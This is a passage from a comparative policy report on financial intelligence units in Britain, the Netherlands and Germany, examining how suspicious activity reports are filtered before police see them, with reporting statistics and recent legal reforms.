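Reporters properly set out such grounds in 52.4 per cent of cases, according to Ropes & Gray's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2019). Simmons & Simmons reports that 12 per cent of consent requests needed further information and that 10 per cent were "seriously deficient" in the information they provided.

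A report could fail the test and still be lawful, because the law did not require a reporter's suspicion to be reasonable. Ropes & Gray describes a widespread perception that many reports were purely defensive. In other cases, the reporter may have had good grounds but explained them badly. A detective searching the database cannot tell these two kinds of report apart, but they need different remedies, because training can improve a badly written report but does not reduce a bank's fear of prosecution.

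The sample is much better evidence about consent requests than about ordinary SARs, because consent requests made up 84 per cent of the sample but only five per cent of the SARs filed that year. A sample of 100 ordinary SARs has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points either way, even if the reviewers chose them at random. If the failure rate for the whole sample had applied to every SAR in 2024–25, about 412,000 reports would have contained no properly stated ground for suspicion. The true number could be much lower or higher, because ordinary SARs may be better or worse than consent requests and reporting has changed since 2018.

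Even so, the finding is a concern because police can search most reports, and no analyst has to apply a legal test first, as FINTRAC's must. A report that states no grounds can therefore reach the database the same way as one that documents a fraud in detail.

Some lawyers would have solved this by requiring a business to have reasonable grounds before it may report. According to Ropes & Gray, some people would see the Commission's decision not to propose this as a missed opportunity. A stricter test should reduce defensive reporting and keep more innocent customers out of the database. The argument against it is that the FIU would lose weak reports that become strong evidence only when combined with another bank's.

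The Commission did recommend ringfencing, under which a bank sets aside the suspicious money and lets the customer use the rest. The NCA was already approving this in certain cases. If the bank suspected only the tile importer's recent cash deposits, he could go on paying his staff from the rest of his account while the unit considered the deposits. A mistaken suspicion would then harm him less, though ringfencing would not keep the bank's report about him from the police.

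The government answered nearly five years later, in the Home Office's *Response to Law Commission review of the SARs regime* (2024). It accepted 13 of the 19 recommendations in full or in part.

### What the unit can still hold back

A unit inside the police can treat some reports differently. The UKFIU withholds certain sensitive reports from general searches. It also sends terrorist-finance SARs directly to the specialist Counter Terrorism Policing network, which received 1,101 in 2024–25, or about one in every 800 SARs. Such routing can protect an investigation from officers who have no part in it, but it does little for the customer, because the report about him goes straight to the officers most interested in him.

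The unit can also put pressure on reporters to write better SARs. According to Ropes & Gray, the NCA neither grants nor refuses a defence when a request does not set out its grounds properly. The business is left without the protection it wanted, so it has a strong reason to explain itself next time. The unit has less leverage over the other 93 per cent of SARs, because the reporters are not waiting for an answer.

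For those, it relies largely on guidance. In the May 2026 magazine, a bank asks whether it should file a SAR whenever it receives a court order or police inquiry. The unit replies that "suspicion must not be inherited". A police inquiry may prompt the bank to review a customer, but the bank has to form its own suspicion before it reports him. Otherwise, some of the SARs in the database would only repeat what the police already suspected. A detective might ask a bank about the tile importer, find a new SAR about him a week later, and take it as independent support, even though the bank filed it only because of the detective's inquiry.

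If the bank does form its own suspicion, it can tick a box on the reporting portal to show that it knows of police interest, which helps a careful reader avoid counting the same suspicion twice. The portal also lets banks add codes that link a SAR to a current alert, as members of Australia's Fintel Alliance do. These measures make the reports easier to sort and interpret but do not reduce the number that police can search.

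The unit's place in government is about to change again. In the National Crime Agency's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26*, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood says that the NCA's functions and staff will be "fully integrated" into a new National Police Service. The Egmont Group's revised charter requires the UKFIU to keep its host agency out of its data, which may be harder inside the new service. The NCA's investigators presumably use SARs, and a larger host would have more investigators.

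Britain could move the database to separate servers and make National Crime Agency officers apply for access like everyone else. That would give the unit more control over who uses the database and might make misuse easier to detect. But the police would still have access, so a detective in Leeds with permission to search could find the report on the tile importer before anyone at the UKFIU had read it.

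## The Netherlands' hybrid unit and its two-step test

The Dutch FIU, FIU-Nederland, is administratively part of the national police, but police officers cannot search its database. They see a transaction only after the unit has declared it suspicious. Britain's unit is also part of a law-enforcement agency, but British police can search most reports themselves.

The IMF and World Bank's handbook listed the Dutch unit as administrative in 2004. The present unit is a hybrid by Egmont's definition because it combines elements of two of Egmont's models. *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* ("large consequences, unknown returns"), a 2026 report by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office, describes the unit as answering to the chief of police for its administration and to the justice minister, who funds it, for its leadership and organisation. The government calls the unit operationally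 independent and plans to secure its position in the law implementing new EU rules. The unit's analysts can consult police systems, but its own database is classified as a "state secret".

### Unusual first, suspicious later

Most EU countries require banks to report suspicious transactions. Dutch banks must report "unusual" ones, which is a lower threshold, and the FIU decides which of them are suspicious. According to the auditors, the Netherlands chose this system so that banks could investigate less deeply before reporting, which leaves more work for the FIU. Projective Group, a consultancy, points out that a bank's report does not yet amount to a suspicion in law.

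FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of report. "Objective" reports, which other countries call threshold reports, follow fixed criteria that vary by sector, such as any credit card payment above 15,000 euros. "Subjective" reports are the Dutch version of SARs. A business files one when it believes a transaction may involve money laundering, an underlying crime or terrorist financing, and it must explain why. In 2025, 60 per cent of the unusual transactions came from threshold reports and 40 per cent from SARs.

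The unit declares a transaction suspicious if its analysis reveals "sufficient investigative interest" or clear links to one of those crimes. This is looser than the Canadian test, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect that the information would be relevant to a listed offence. Dutch analysts can apparently forward a transaction because investigators would want it, even if its link to a crime is unclear.

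### Three routes to a declaration

In 2025 the unit declared 92,043 transactions suspicious and put them into 15,068 case files for police and other services. The transactions reached those files by three routes.

| Route | Transactions | Share | Case files | Transactions per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with investigators' lists of suspects | 47,047 | 51% | 12,143 | 4 |
| The unit's own investigations | 37,545 | 41% | 2,537 | 15 |
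| Request from an investigative service | 7,451 | 8% | 388 | 19 |
| **Total** | **92,043** | **100%** | **15,068** | **6** |

The first route is "semi-automatic". Software continuously compares the reports with lists of suspects that investigative services have validated. When a name matches, the unit declares the transaction suspicious and forwards it.

The unit's own investigations take much more work. Analysts search the database for transactions related to priority themes, such as healthcare fraud or corruption. A second group of analysts picks which of the results to investigate. They seek information on the people involved from tax, land, company and population registers, police systems and foreign FIUs, and can ask the bank questions. A colleague checks the conclusion, and a member of the management team makes the declaration. This route also includes requests from foreign FIUs, which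 accounted for 3,351 of the 37,545 transactions.

The third route begins when a special investigative service, such as the FIOD, which investigates tax crime, asks the unit for a targeted analysis in an open criminal case.

If the tile importer banked in Utrecht, his bank would report the eleven cash deposits and explain why they seemed odd. If a drug squad had already registered him as a suspect, the software would find the report and the squad would receive it. If nobody suspected him, the report would reach the police only if an analyst chose it from the results of a themed search.

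### Matching finds people the police already know

Matches and requests produced 59 per cent of the suspicious transactions in 2025 and 83 per cent of the case files. In these cases the police or another service had already identified a suspect. Through its own investigations, which have the best chance of finding a new suspect, the unit passed on about one in 80 of the transactions it received that year. Some of these investigations may also have begun with names from the police, because the unit chooses its themes partly according to investigators' priorities.

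The audit office counts this among the weaknesses of the unit's method. A person can match only if the police already know of him, and the unit has no system for ranking the remaining reports by risk. A careful launderer without a police record can therefore go unnoticed in the database even if his bank files a detailed report. Matching also reproduces any bias in the lists it compares. If the police register too many suspects from one group and banks report that group too readily, its members will match more often than their conduct warrants.

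FIU-the Netherlands replies that investigators regularly learn something new from matches, such as assets they had not found or a suspect's financial dealings with people they had not noticed. Matching also gives police information without a detective having to ask for it, which Canada's system does badly. Canadian police have to write to FINTRAC about a suspect, and FINTRAC received only 2,268 such records in 2024–25. The Dutch software produced more than five times as many case files in a country with less than half as many people.

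Matching gives the police much of what direct access would, at least for people they already suspect, without opening everyone else's reports to them. The exposure share is zero under the stricter definition, which accepts the semi-automatic declaration as a decision by the FIU. One could argue that such a declaration is hardly a decision, but counting every matched transaction as open to the police would raise the share to only about 1.6 per cent.

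The unit's own investigations also seem easier to disrupt than the matching. In 2025 the unit passed on 39 per cent fewer transactions from its investigations than the year before, compared with 12 per cent fewer from matches. The unit says that output from investigations always fluctuates, and also mentions that experienced investigators left, new ones were being trained and staff spent time testing new software.

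### How a new reporting rule changes the share

The dissemination share fell from 14 per cent in 2020 to about three per cent in 2025.

| Year | Unusual transactions received | Declared suspicious | Dissemination share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 722,247 | 103,947 | 14% |
| 2021 | 1,230,411 | 96,676 | 8% |
| 2022 | 1,896,176 | 91,893 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,334,167 | 180,578 | 8% |
| 2024 | 3,484,373 | 118,408 | 3% |
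| 2025 | over 3 million | 92,043 | 3% |

At first sight the unit has become much more selective. But apart from 2023 it declared roughly 90,000 to 120,000 transactions suspicious every year, while the number it received more than quadrupled. Most of the fall in the share therefore comes from the growth in reporting. (The shares are approximate, because the unit keeps reports for five years and can declare an old one suspicious.)

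New reporting rules can quickly change the number of reports received. In 2018 the unit received about 750,000 unusual transactions, according to NL Times, an English-language news site. Almost half were reported under a new duty covering transactions involving high-risk countries, and without these the total would have been 394,743. The unit declared 57,950 transactions suspicious that year, or 7.7 per cent of everything it received. Without the country reports the share would be 14.7 per cent, assuming few of them were declared suspicious. The government later abolished the high-risk-country criterion, according to Projective Group, so the share could have moved by several percentage points before and after without any change in how analysts worked.

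Credit card companies filed 10,771 reports in 2023. They filed more than 420,000 in 2024, after their supervisor, the central bank, told them to report all forms of fraud, including old cases where necessary. In 2025 they filed about 191,000. Crypto companies' reports fell by more than 40 per cent that year, because a 15,000-euro criterion was dropped and, under EU licensing rules, many foreign firms no longer had to report in the Netherlands.

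Businesses also differ in how they group transactions into reports. If a fraudster takes 1,000 euros from a victim a hundred times, one bank may file a single report for 100,000 euros and another may file a hundred reports, and the unit accepts both. A single large case can also inflate the number of suspicious transactions. In the Caribbean Netherlands, three islands with their own reporting system, the number of case files fell from 61 to 44 in 2025 while suspicious transactions rose from 249 to 1,955, partly because of one study of underground banking.

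Measuring SARs and threshold reports separately is more informative. In 2025, SARs made up only 40 per cent of what the unit received but accounted for about 87 per cent of the transactions it declared suspicious. If it received three million transactions, it passed on about 6.7 per cent of the SARs and 0.7 per cent of the threshold reports. A SAR, which is based on a bank's judgement, was therefore about ten times as likely as a threshold report to reach investigators.

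Some of that difference probably has nothing to do with the banks' judgement. Payment service providers, which process online payments for shops, filed well over a million reports, 89 per cent of them threshold reports. Nine in ten of their transactions had no link to the Netherlands, as when a German customer pays an Italian shop through a Dutch company. Names in such reports are unlikely to appear on a Dutch police list. The unit shares these transactions with the FIUs of the countries concerned.

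### The other 97 per cent

The Algemene Rekenkamer found that the unit does not record which reports its staff have looked at or assessed. Nobody can therefore work out how many of the remaining 97 per cent of transactions the staff cleared and how many they never read.

The second group must be very large, because the unit has only about 64 full-time staff to analyse transactions and decide whether they are suspicious. To cover all three million, each would have to read more than 200 every working day. The auditors concluded that the unit cannot assess everything it receives with its present, partly manual method. The unit has no written guide for choosing transactions from a search and relies on its analysts' professional skill, so two analysts may choose differently from the same results.

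The eight banks in the audit employed about 13,000 full-time staff to combat money laundering in 2024, or about 200 for every analyst at the FIU. About one in five employees across the sector does this work, according to DutchNews.nl's *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026). Most of them presumably check customers rather than write reports. Still, the lower reporting bar was meant to keep the banks' burden light, and the Dutch system has clearly not done that.

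Having so many staff does not guarantee good reports. The auditors scored 647 bank reports from 2023 on a scale from one to six, checking, for instance, whether the bank had explained why it looked at the transaction. The averages for five larger banks ranged from 4.9 down to 2.7. At one large bank, quality dropped sharply during a week in which it filed unusually many reports, mainly because it used standard texts without explaining the particular case. There were signs that such peaks follow the central bank's deadlines for banks to correct earlier failings. This looks a lot like defensive reporting, although the auditors did not investigate the banks themselves.

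The FIU could help by telling banks which reports are useful, but it has only one relationship manager for the entire banking sector. It also says it has no legal basis for telling a bank why it declared a particular transaction suspicious. This secrecy protects customers and investigations, but it makes it harder for banks to learn what to report.

A closed database also does little for customers whose bank has already acted against them. The auditors could not quote the secret reports, so they wrote fictional ones based on what they had read. In one, a woman receives about 150 euros in small payments from relatives, which she says will help pay for her sister's operation in Iraq. She cannot document this and stops answering questions, so the bank closes her account and reports her. She loses the account even if the police never see the report.

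The auditors also examined 217 reports that banks had filed on suspicion of money laundering. They found that 61.8 per cent concerned someone with a foreign-sounding name, which was out of proportion to the share of people in the Netherlands with a migrant background. Sanctions rules and lists of high-risk countries may explain part of this disparity, but the auditors could not establish that they explain all of it. The auditors found no sign of discrimination in the FIU's own work.

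### What the police do with the files

Investigators who receive the FIU's files remain free to set their own priorities. The FIU sent half of the files from its own investigations in 2025 to the national police and 43 per cent to the FIOD.

Some of these files clearly mattered, and in one the unit did the work that the handbook expected of a buffer. Three banks had reported several dozen transactions by two healthcare companies, mainly because of the many cash withdrawals. The unit's analysts found that one of the people involved had an extensive criminal record, that the companies were remarkably profitable but reported very low labour costs, and that a liquidator had already established that two of those involved had committed fraud. The labour inspectorate later arrested several people on suspicion of laundering more than one million euros.

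In another case, a crypto exchange reported that a customer had sent bitcoins to addresses with suspected links to terrorist organisations. The FIOD investigated because of the report and arrested the man in March 2025. Other files have effects outside the courts, which a count of prosecutions would not include. A project on smuggling and corruption at ports and Schiphol airport produced 89 files, and one of them led a company to dismiss an employee after investigators consulted the company.

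These are selected successes, so they do not show how often the files lead to results. The audit office left police use of the files out of its 2026 study because it had examined the subject in 2022. It concluded then that the fight against money laundering had improved, but that the FIU, investigators and prosecutors could not guarantee that the riskiest signals would be investigated further and lead to prosecution. In 2026 it found no evaluation of what the whole effort against money laundering achieves.

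In 2022 the government promised measurable targets, but the plan it published in 2025 no longer included them. The ministers of finance and justice replied to the auditors that they still intended to make the results more visible and had listed this as an action in December 2025.

### The end of the unusual transaction

From 2027, new EU rules will require Dutch businesses to report suspicious transactions instead of unusual ones, and the present list of fixed criteria will lapse. The FIU will still decide what to send to investigators, but the bank will first have to judge that a transaction is suspicious.

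The FIU expects fewer threshold reports but no fall in SARs, noting that banks already have large compliance departments and little appetite for risk. If it is right, the dissemination share will jump. Without threshold reports, the unit would have received about 1.2 million transactions in 2025 and declared about 80,000 of them suspicious, or 6.7 per cent instead of 3. A minister could present that increase as proof that the new rules had more than doubled the quality of reporting, even though the SARs and the decisions about them would have been the same.

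## Germany's move from a police unit to a customs unit

Of the six countries, Germany comes closest to offering a before-and-after test of a buffer. In 2017 the government changed its FIU from a police unit to an administrative one by moving it to the customs administration, which answers to the finance ministry.

Reports piled up at the new unit within months, and three years after the move investigators searched its offices. But the government had also replaced 16 police offices with a single unit, and over the following years banks and other businesses filed several times as many reports. The unit's problems therefore don't by themselves show that buffers work less well than police units.

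### From 16 police offices to one unit in Cologne

Before 2017 the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) shared the FIU's work with the criminal police offices of the 16 states. A bank's report went to the state office, where officers assessed it, according to Justizblatt Rheinland-Pfalz, one state's justice gazette. If the tile importer had banked in Hanover, the Lower Saxony police would have received the report about him with no buffer between them and the bank, and could have checked him against their own files.

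Banks throughout Germany now report to the customs unit in Cologne. If its analysts link the money to a crime, they send an "analysis report" to the responsible authorities, mostly state police offices and prosecutors. The report about the importer therefore goes from Hanover to Cologne, and its contents return to Hanover only if the analysts find such a link.

Beyond what the unit chooses to send, the police can request data they need to prevent or prosecute money laundering and terrorist financing, according to the FIU's annual report for 2024. German law also lets them retrieve some data automatically. The database is therefore less closed than Canada's, and a count of analysis reports understates what the police can read.

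The government moved the FIU from the police to customs in the law that implemented the European Union's fourth money-laundering directive. The directive did not require this, and the Dutch unit stayed with the police under the same directive. A central filter was attractive because it could connect an account in Hanover with one in Munich and spare detectives the weakest reports. In a letter about the draft law, the finance ministry also said it wanted the unit to coordinate other authorities, especially the states' supervisors (Bundesministerium der Finanzen, 2016).

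The same letter, from December 2016, states that the ministries had not yet agreed on the details of the unit's design. The finance ministry added this statement at the request of the interior ministry, which is responsible for the BKA. The law took effect the following June, so the new unit had at most about six months to prepare under settled rules.

### Two payments that could not wait

By the end of 2017 the BDK, a detectives' union, was warning that thousands of reports had piled up at customs. It repeated the warning in *Geldwäsche bekämpfen oder nicht?* ("Fight money laundering or not?", 2021), adding that there had been many complaints ever since the move. The union represents police officers and has an interest in the work returning to them, but it conceded that some things had been wrong before 2017.

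When a German bank reports a payment that it has not yet made, it must normally hold the money until the authorities consent or until the end of the third working day after the report. As in Britain, the bank may treat silence as consent. Two such urgent reports reached Lower Saxony's police late, according to Landtag Niedersachsen's *Aufarbeitung von Missständen bei der Bekämpfung von Geldwäsche und Terrorfinanzierung*, a parliamentary paper that answers a question about failings at the unit. Both banks had expressly pointed out the deadline.

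| Bank | Amount held | Report to the FIU | End of third working day | Arrival at state police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidor Bank | €68,514.41 | 21 November 2017 | 24 November 2017 | 1 December 2017 |
| Commerzbank | €708.49 | 11 June 2018 | 14 June 2018 | 7 August 2018 |

The police heard about the first payment a week after the waiting period ended, and about the second nearly eight weeks after. Under the old arrangement, both reports would have gone straight to the state police. In these two cases, the added step directly caused the delay that the handbook predicted for administrative units.

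The state government knew of only these two cases, and one involved about 700 euros. But Lower Saxony is one of 16 states, and its police could count only the urgent reports that eventually arrived, not any that the unit left unread.

### The Osnabrück investigation

In July 2020 investigators searched the FIU. *Strafrechtliche Ermittlungen gegen die Anti-Geldwäschebehörde der Bundesregierung* (Schinnenburg, Seestern-Pauly and colleagues), a parliamentary question from the liberal FDP, cited press reports that prosecutors in Osnabrück suspected several of the unit's officials of obstructing justice in office.

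On 9 September 2021, news broke that prosecutors and police from Osnabrück had searched the federal ministries of finance and justice as part of the investigation. The suspects were FIU employees, according to Landtag Niedersachsen's *Ermittlungen gegen Mitarbeiter der Financial Intelligence Unit* (2021), an exchange between a member of the state parliament and the state's justice ministry. A court in Osnabrück had apparently approved the searches on 10 August, according to Vixio's trade-press article *German FIU Under Money Laundering Suspicion* (2021). The article describes the suspicion as collusion in money laundering, a much graver accusation than failing to pass on reports.

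An official obstructs justice in office by intentionally or knowingly preventing the punishment of a criminal. Failing to forward a report could amount to this offence if the official has read the report and seen that it shows a crime. The offence is much harder to apply to a report that nobody has opened, because nobody knows what it contains. The searches show that prosecutors suspected an offence, but not that anyone at the unit committed one.

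The research service of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, examined the legal questions twice. *Einzelfragen zum Straftatbestand der Strafvereitelung im Amt* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2020) and a second paper (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2021) each have a separate section on criminal liability in an overloaded authority. An official with 50 reports and time to read 20 can only choose which 30 to leave unread, and the German dispute was about whether the law allowed the unit to make that choice.

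### Must somebody read every report?

The FIU sorted incoming reports by risk and did not examine all of them in depth. Under the Money Laundering Act of 2017, the unit was to analyse the reports it received to check whether they were connected with money laundering, terrorist financing or another crime. Critics took this to mean that the unit had to assess every report before deciding which ones to send on.

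A practical argument supports the strict reading. Before the move, officers at a state police office assessed each report, so the bank's suspicion at least reached someone who could act on it. After the move, the FIU was the only office certain to receive the report. If it set the report aside, police would come across it only if they already had a reason to ask about the customer. In the United States, thousands of detectives can still find a SAR that the FIU ignores, but Germany had no comparable safeguard.

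The argument for sorting reports by risk is that a duty to treat them all equally can lead to worse decisions. An analyst who must work through reports in the order they arrive may spend a day on a pensioner's cash withdrawal while a large payment leaves the country. FATF's standard also permits sorting by risk, but a German court would have had to decide what the German statute required.

Some of the disagreement is over what counts as an assessment. Software can compare every report with lists of names and known patterns within seconds, and an analyst can then read the reports it ranks highest. The unit can therefore claim to have checked everything, but a critic can object that software cannot assess a bank's explanation of why a customer's story made no sense.

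### The amendment of 2023

The government settled the question by changing the law. Its bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der risikobasierten Arbeitsweise der Zentralstelle für Finanztransaktionsuntersuchungen* (2023), acknowledged that the unit had had considerable difficulty processing reports since 2017, and said that German, European and international bodies expected different things of it.

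The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, approved the amendment on 20 October 2023. The amendment directs the unit to concentrate on money laundering and terrorist financing and to organise its work by risk, using automated procedures where they help. *Bundesrat stimmt Gesetz zur Bekämpfung von Geldwäsche und Terrorfinanzierung zu* (Thomas, 2023) reports the Bundesrat as saying that the amendment mainly strengthened the unit's filter function, so that it could better choose which reports need deeper analysis.

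The act took effect on 18 November 2023. *Gesetz zur Stärkung der risikobasierten Arbeitsweise der Zentralstelle für Finanztransaktionsuntersuchungen* (Glaab, 2023), a lawyer's comment on the act, describes its purpose as clarifying the general principle of risk-based work. "Clarifying" suggests that the unit was already allowed to work this way. Critics could reply that a unit already acting lawfully would hardly have needed an amendment. Officials who set aside low-risk reports can now cite the statute.

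The detectives' union rejected the draft. Its chairman, Dirk Peglow, argued that the finance ministry had blamed the wrong cause when it pointed to differing expectations of the unit's role (BDK (2023)). The objection has some force, because if the unit fell behind for lack of information or analysts, a law that lets it leave reports unexamined would make the backlog legal without getting detectives the reports they need.

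The states also wanted to amend section 31 of the Money Laundering Act, which governs the information that the FIU can obtain from other German authorities. Their proposals appear in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2023), which sets out the Bundesrat's comments and the government's reply. This access matters a great deal to a unit that sorts reports by risk, because a report's rank can depend on what the police already know about the customer.

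A unit can test its ranking by fully examining a random sample of low-ranked reports. If the German unit did this with one report in a hundred, it would examine about 3,700 a year at the 2025 level. At an hour each, that would take a little more than two full-time employees. The unit could then estimate how many good leads it was missing, which it can't learn by following either the old duty or the new one.

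### More reports and fewer analyses

The unit published its 2025 figures in July 2026. PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary on a legal website, gives the main ones.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 265,708 | 374,693 | +41% |
| Transactions in those reports | about 1.7 million | about 3.2 million | +88% |
| Analysis reports sent on | 87,731 | 67,024 | −24% |
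| Analysis reports per 100 reports received | 33 | 18 | |
| Replies from prosecutors | 41,821 | 41,743 | 0% |
| Cases in which the FIU halted transactions | 50 | 106 | +112% |

The unit produced 18 analysis reports per 100 SARs received, but the share of SARs it passed on is unknown because one analysis can draw on many SARs. A single investigation into call-centre fraud, called Barrakuda, used 110. If the average analysis drew on two SARs and no SAR appeared twice, the unit would have passed on about 36 per cent of what it received.

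The fall from 33 to 18 is easier to interpret. A little more than half of it comes from the growth in reports, and the rest from the unit sending out fewer analyses. The FIU says it is concentrating on riskier and more complex cases, which take longer but should give investigators better intelligence. That may be true, but a unit that could not keep up would produce the same two figures, and PayTechLaw notes that the annual report contains nothing on delays, capacity limits or structural misjudgements.

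About two-thirds of the growth came from digital financial firms, mostly online-only banks. They filed 34,357 reports in 2024 and 108,158 in 2025, according to *Neobanken verstärkt im Visier von Betrügern* (2026), a news-agency report. The FIU attributes the increase to online account opening, large numbers of payments, customers who trade in crypto and greater exposure to fraud. A few firms can therefore change the national total considerably even if the amount of crime stays the same.

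The unit stopped payments worth 751.8 million euros, including 585 million in a single case. The year before, it had stopped 18.8 million. In 55 of the 106 cases, the unit acted on information from foreign authorities. The other 51 began in some other way, which is about one for every 7,300 reports received.

Prosecutors tell the FIU how their cases end. Of the 41,743 replies they sent in 2025, only 1,669 concerned a judgment, penalty order, other court decision or indictment. In the other 96 per cent, they had dropped the case.

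The FIU points out that investigators regularly use its material to pursue the underlying crime, so this apparently very low yield does not mean that 96 per cent of the analyses were useless. For example, a prosecutor might drop the laundering case against the tile importer but use the same bank records to help convict him of customs fraud. However, PayTechLaw notes that the annual report has no solid data on how often this happens. The replies also concern cases that may have begun in earlier years, so one cannot divide the 1,669 results by the 67,024 analyses of 2025.

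The figure is still worrying for the customers. German prosecutors must generally investigate when they have sufficient indications of a crime, so sending them a weak file uses their time and can make an innocent person a suspect, which a buffer is partly meant to prevent. The unit now sends fewer analyses, and if it is selecting them better, the share of dropped cases should fall over the next few years.

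In the unit's best-known recent case, a criminal network created about 19 million fake online subscriptions between 2016 and 2021 and charged them to the cards of more than 4.3 million people. The FIU analysed some 14 million transactions before police in ten countries carried out raids in November 2025. PayTechLaw asks why the fraud went undetected for years despite several hundred SARs. The fraud began under the police unit and continued for about four years under the customs unit, so neither unit caught it early.

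Since 1 March 2026 the unit's system has rejected reports with missing mandatory fields. This should make reports easier for software to sort, but it may not make them better, since a bank can fill in every field of a report it files only to protect itself.

### What the move caused and what merely came with it

Germany moved all 16 states to the new system at once, so no state kept the old one. Any estimate of the move's effects has to rely on comparisons with other countries and on how the system works.

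The growth in reporting is the easiest factor to separate from the move. The number of reports has multiplied since 2017, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung des Finanzausschusses* (2023), the finance committee's recommendation on the amendment. The move might explain some of this growth, if the handbook is right that banks report more readily to a neutral office. But a unit at the BKA would probably have seen a similar increase. SARs in Britain rose by 87 per cent between 2017–18 and 2024–25 with the FIU inside the police throughout, and the Dutch total more than quadrupled in five years.

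The effect of staffing is harder to judge. In 2017 the customs unit took over the first assessment of reports from police officers in 16 states, and it had to work with new procedures and new staff. That alone could explain a large backlog in the first months. The unit now employs 587 people. If all of them only assessed reports, each would handle about three per working day. That would leave time for someone to look at every report but not to investigate each one thoroughly, and many of the staff have other duties. A staff shortage therefore explains the early failures better than it explains the present choice to set reports aside.

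The move made police information harder to get, because the unit no longer belonged to the organisation that held the files. Germany had not solved this problem before moving the unit. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Bekämpfung von Finanzkriminalität*, a later government bill, acknowledged that FATF had criticised the cooperation between law enforcement and the FIU in August 2022. But the Dutch arrangement shows that parliament can give an administrative unit's analysts access to police files without giving detectives access to the unit's reports.

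The model itself adds a step, which delays urgent reports unless the unit handles them separately and fast, as the two payments in Lower Saxony showed. It also makes a mistake by the central unit much less likely to come to light, because reports no longer go to the state police. The benefit is that police no longer automatically receive every report about an innocent customer. To tell whether the buffer also improved the cases that reach prosecutors, one would need the share of cases prosecutors dropped before 2017, counted in the same way.

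### Staying with customs

German governments have not tried to return the FIU to the police. The previous government wanted to move it into a new federal office against financial crime, alongside a new body of investigators. Bundestag papers give 1 June 2025 as the planned transfer date and also mention a special parliamentary panel to oversee the FIU. The coalition quarrelled over the plan and never passed it.

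The present finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, has dropped the plan for a new office. Presse Augsburg's *Klingbeil plant keine neue Behörde zur Geldwäsche-Bekämpfung* reports that he will keep the FIU within customs but make it more independent in its work and organisation, as international rules require. He also wants Germany to be ready for FATF's next review, due in 2028 or 2029.

The Bundestag passed the customs reform in November 2026, but the Bundesrat has yet to approve it (Knauth (2026), *Mehr Schlagkraft für den Zoll gegen Finanzkriminalität*). The government wants it to take effect on 1 January 2027. The bill aims to improve data exchange between the FIU and other bodies, according to the Bundestag's *Stärkung der Zollverwaltung und Bekämpfung der Finanzkriminalität* (2026), so the government evidently still considers the unit's links with other authorities inadequate nine years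 after the move.

The reform would also let customs set up specialised units to investigate international money laundering. These investigators would want the FIU's intelligence and would work for the same administration as the analysts who decide what investigators receive. Germany moved its FIU out of the police partly to put a filter between banks and detectives, and it may soon have to keep the unit's reports separate from customs' own detectives.

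## How well the six units filter, and why it is hard to measure

In Canada, the Netherlands and, for the most part, Germany, the FIU decides which reports the police see. In the United States, Australia and Britain, police and other agencies can search for reports themselves.

| Unit | Official model | Who can search raw reports | Test before police see a report | Latest yearly volume | Known yield or backlog |
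|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (FinCEN) | Administrative | Users at 464 agencies | None, once the agency has an agreement | 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million cash reports | 11.7% of IRS criminal investigations began with a report |
| Australia (AUSTRAC) | Administrative | 4,801 users at 42 agencies, not all of whom may read SARs | None, once AUSTRAC has authorised the official | 452,951 SARs among about 235 million reports | Partners confirmed an outcome for 50% of one group of analyses |
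| Canada (FINTRAC) | Administrative | FINTRAC only | Reasonable grounds to suspect relevance to money laundering, terrorist financing or sanctions evasion | Over 30 million reports, nearly all threshold reports | About 1.6% of reports sent on, after four months on average |
| United Kingdom (UKFIU) | Law enforcement | Police and other agencies, except for some sensitive reports | None for most reports | 866,616 SARs | One freezing or similar order for every 28 consent requests |
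| Netherlands (FIU-Nederland) | Hybrid | The FIU only | Enough interest for investigators, or a clear link to crime | Over 3 million transactions | About 3% sent on, with no record of how many others anyone read |
| Germany | Administrative | The FIU, though police can retrieve some data | A link to money laundering, terrorist financing or another crime | 374,693 reports | 96% of prosecutors' replies concerned dropped cases |

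### The official model is a poor guide

Four of the six units are administrative, the type that Egmont calls a buffer. FINTRAC and FinCEN are both of this type, but they differ in how well they filter. The Dutch unit is administratively part of the national police, yet it keeps customers' data from detectives far better than FinCEN, which is part of a finance ministry.

The IMF and World Bank's 2004 classification is little better as a guide to which units are buffers. Both of its police units, the British and the German, gave the police the reports, but its four administrative units split evenly, with the American and Australian databases open to other agencies and the Canadian and Dutch ones closed. Six countries are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that an administrative FIU need not be a buffer. Finding out whether a particular unit is one requires reading the law or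 the agreements on access.

Staffing may explain part of the difference. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) compared FinCEN with the Australian, Canadian and British units, and its figures show that FinCEN could have filtered little even if Congress had wanted it to.

| 2019–20 | SARs received | Staff | SARs per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN | 2,400,215 | 272 | 8,800 |
| AUSTRAC | 265,000 | 405 | 650 |
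| FINTRAC | 386,102 | 355 | 1,100 |

The real gap is somewhat smaller, because many of the Australian and Canadian staff inspect businesses, a job that other agencies mostly do in the United States. Even so, direct access lets a government run a very large reporting system with a small FIU, because most of the people who read the reports work at other agencies. A government that later wanted to end that access would have to hire analysts as well as change the rules.

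### The units count different things

The six units can't be meaningfully ranked by dissemination share because they receive different kinds of report. Britain's unit counts only reports of suspicion, while nearly all the reports in Canada's total are of transactions that met a threshold.

This makes the Canadian share very hard to interpret. The 511,480 reports behind FINTRAC's disclosures in 2024–25 were a tiny part of its intake, but they outnumbered all the SARs it received in 2019–20. The 511,480 reports aren't broken down into SARs and threshold reports, so FINTRAC could have passed on most of its SARs or only a few.

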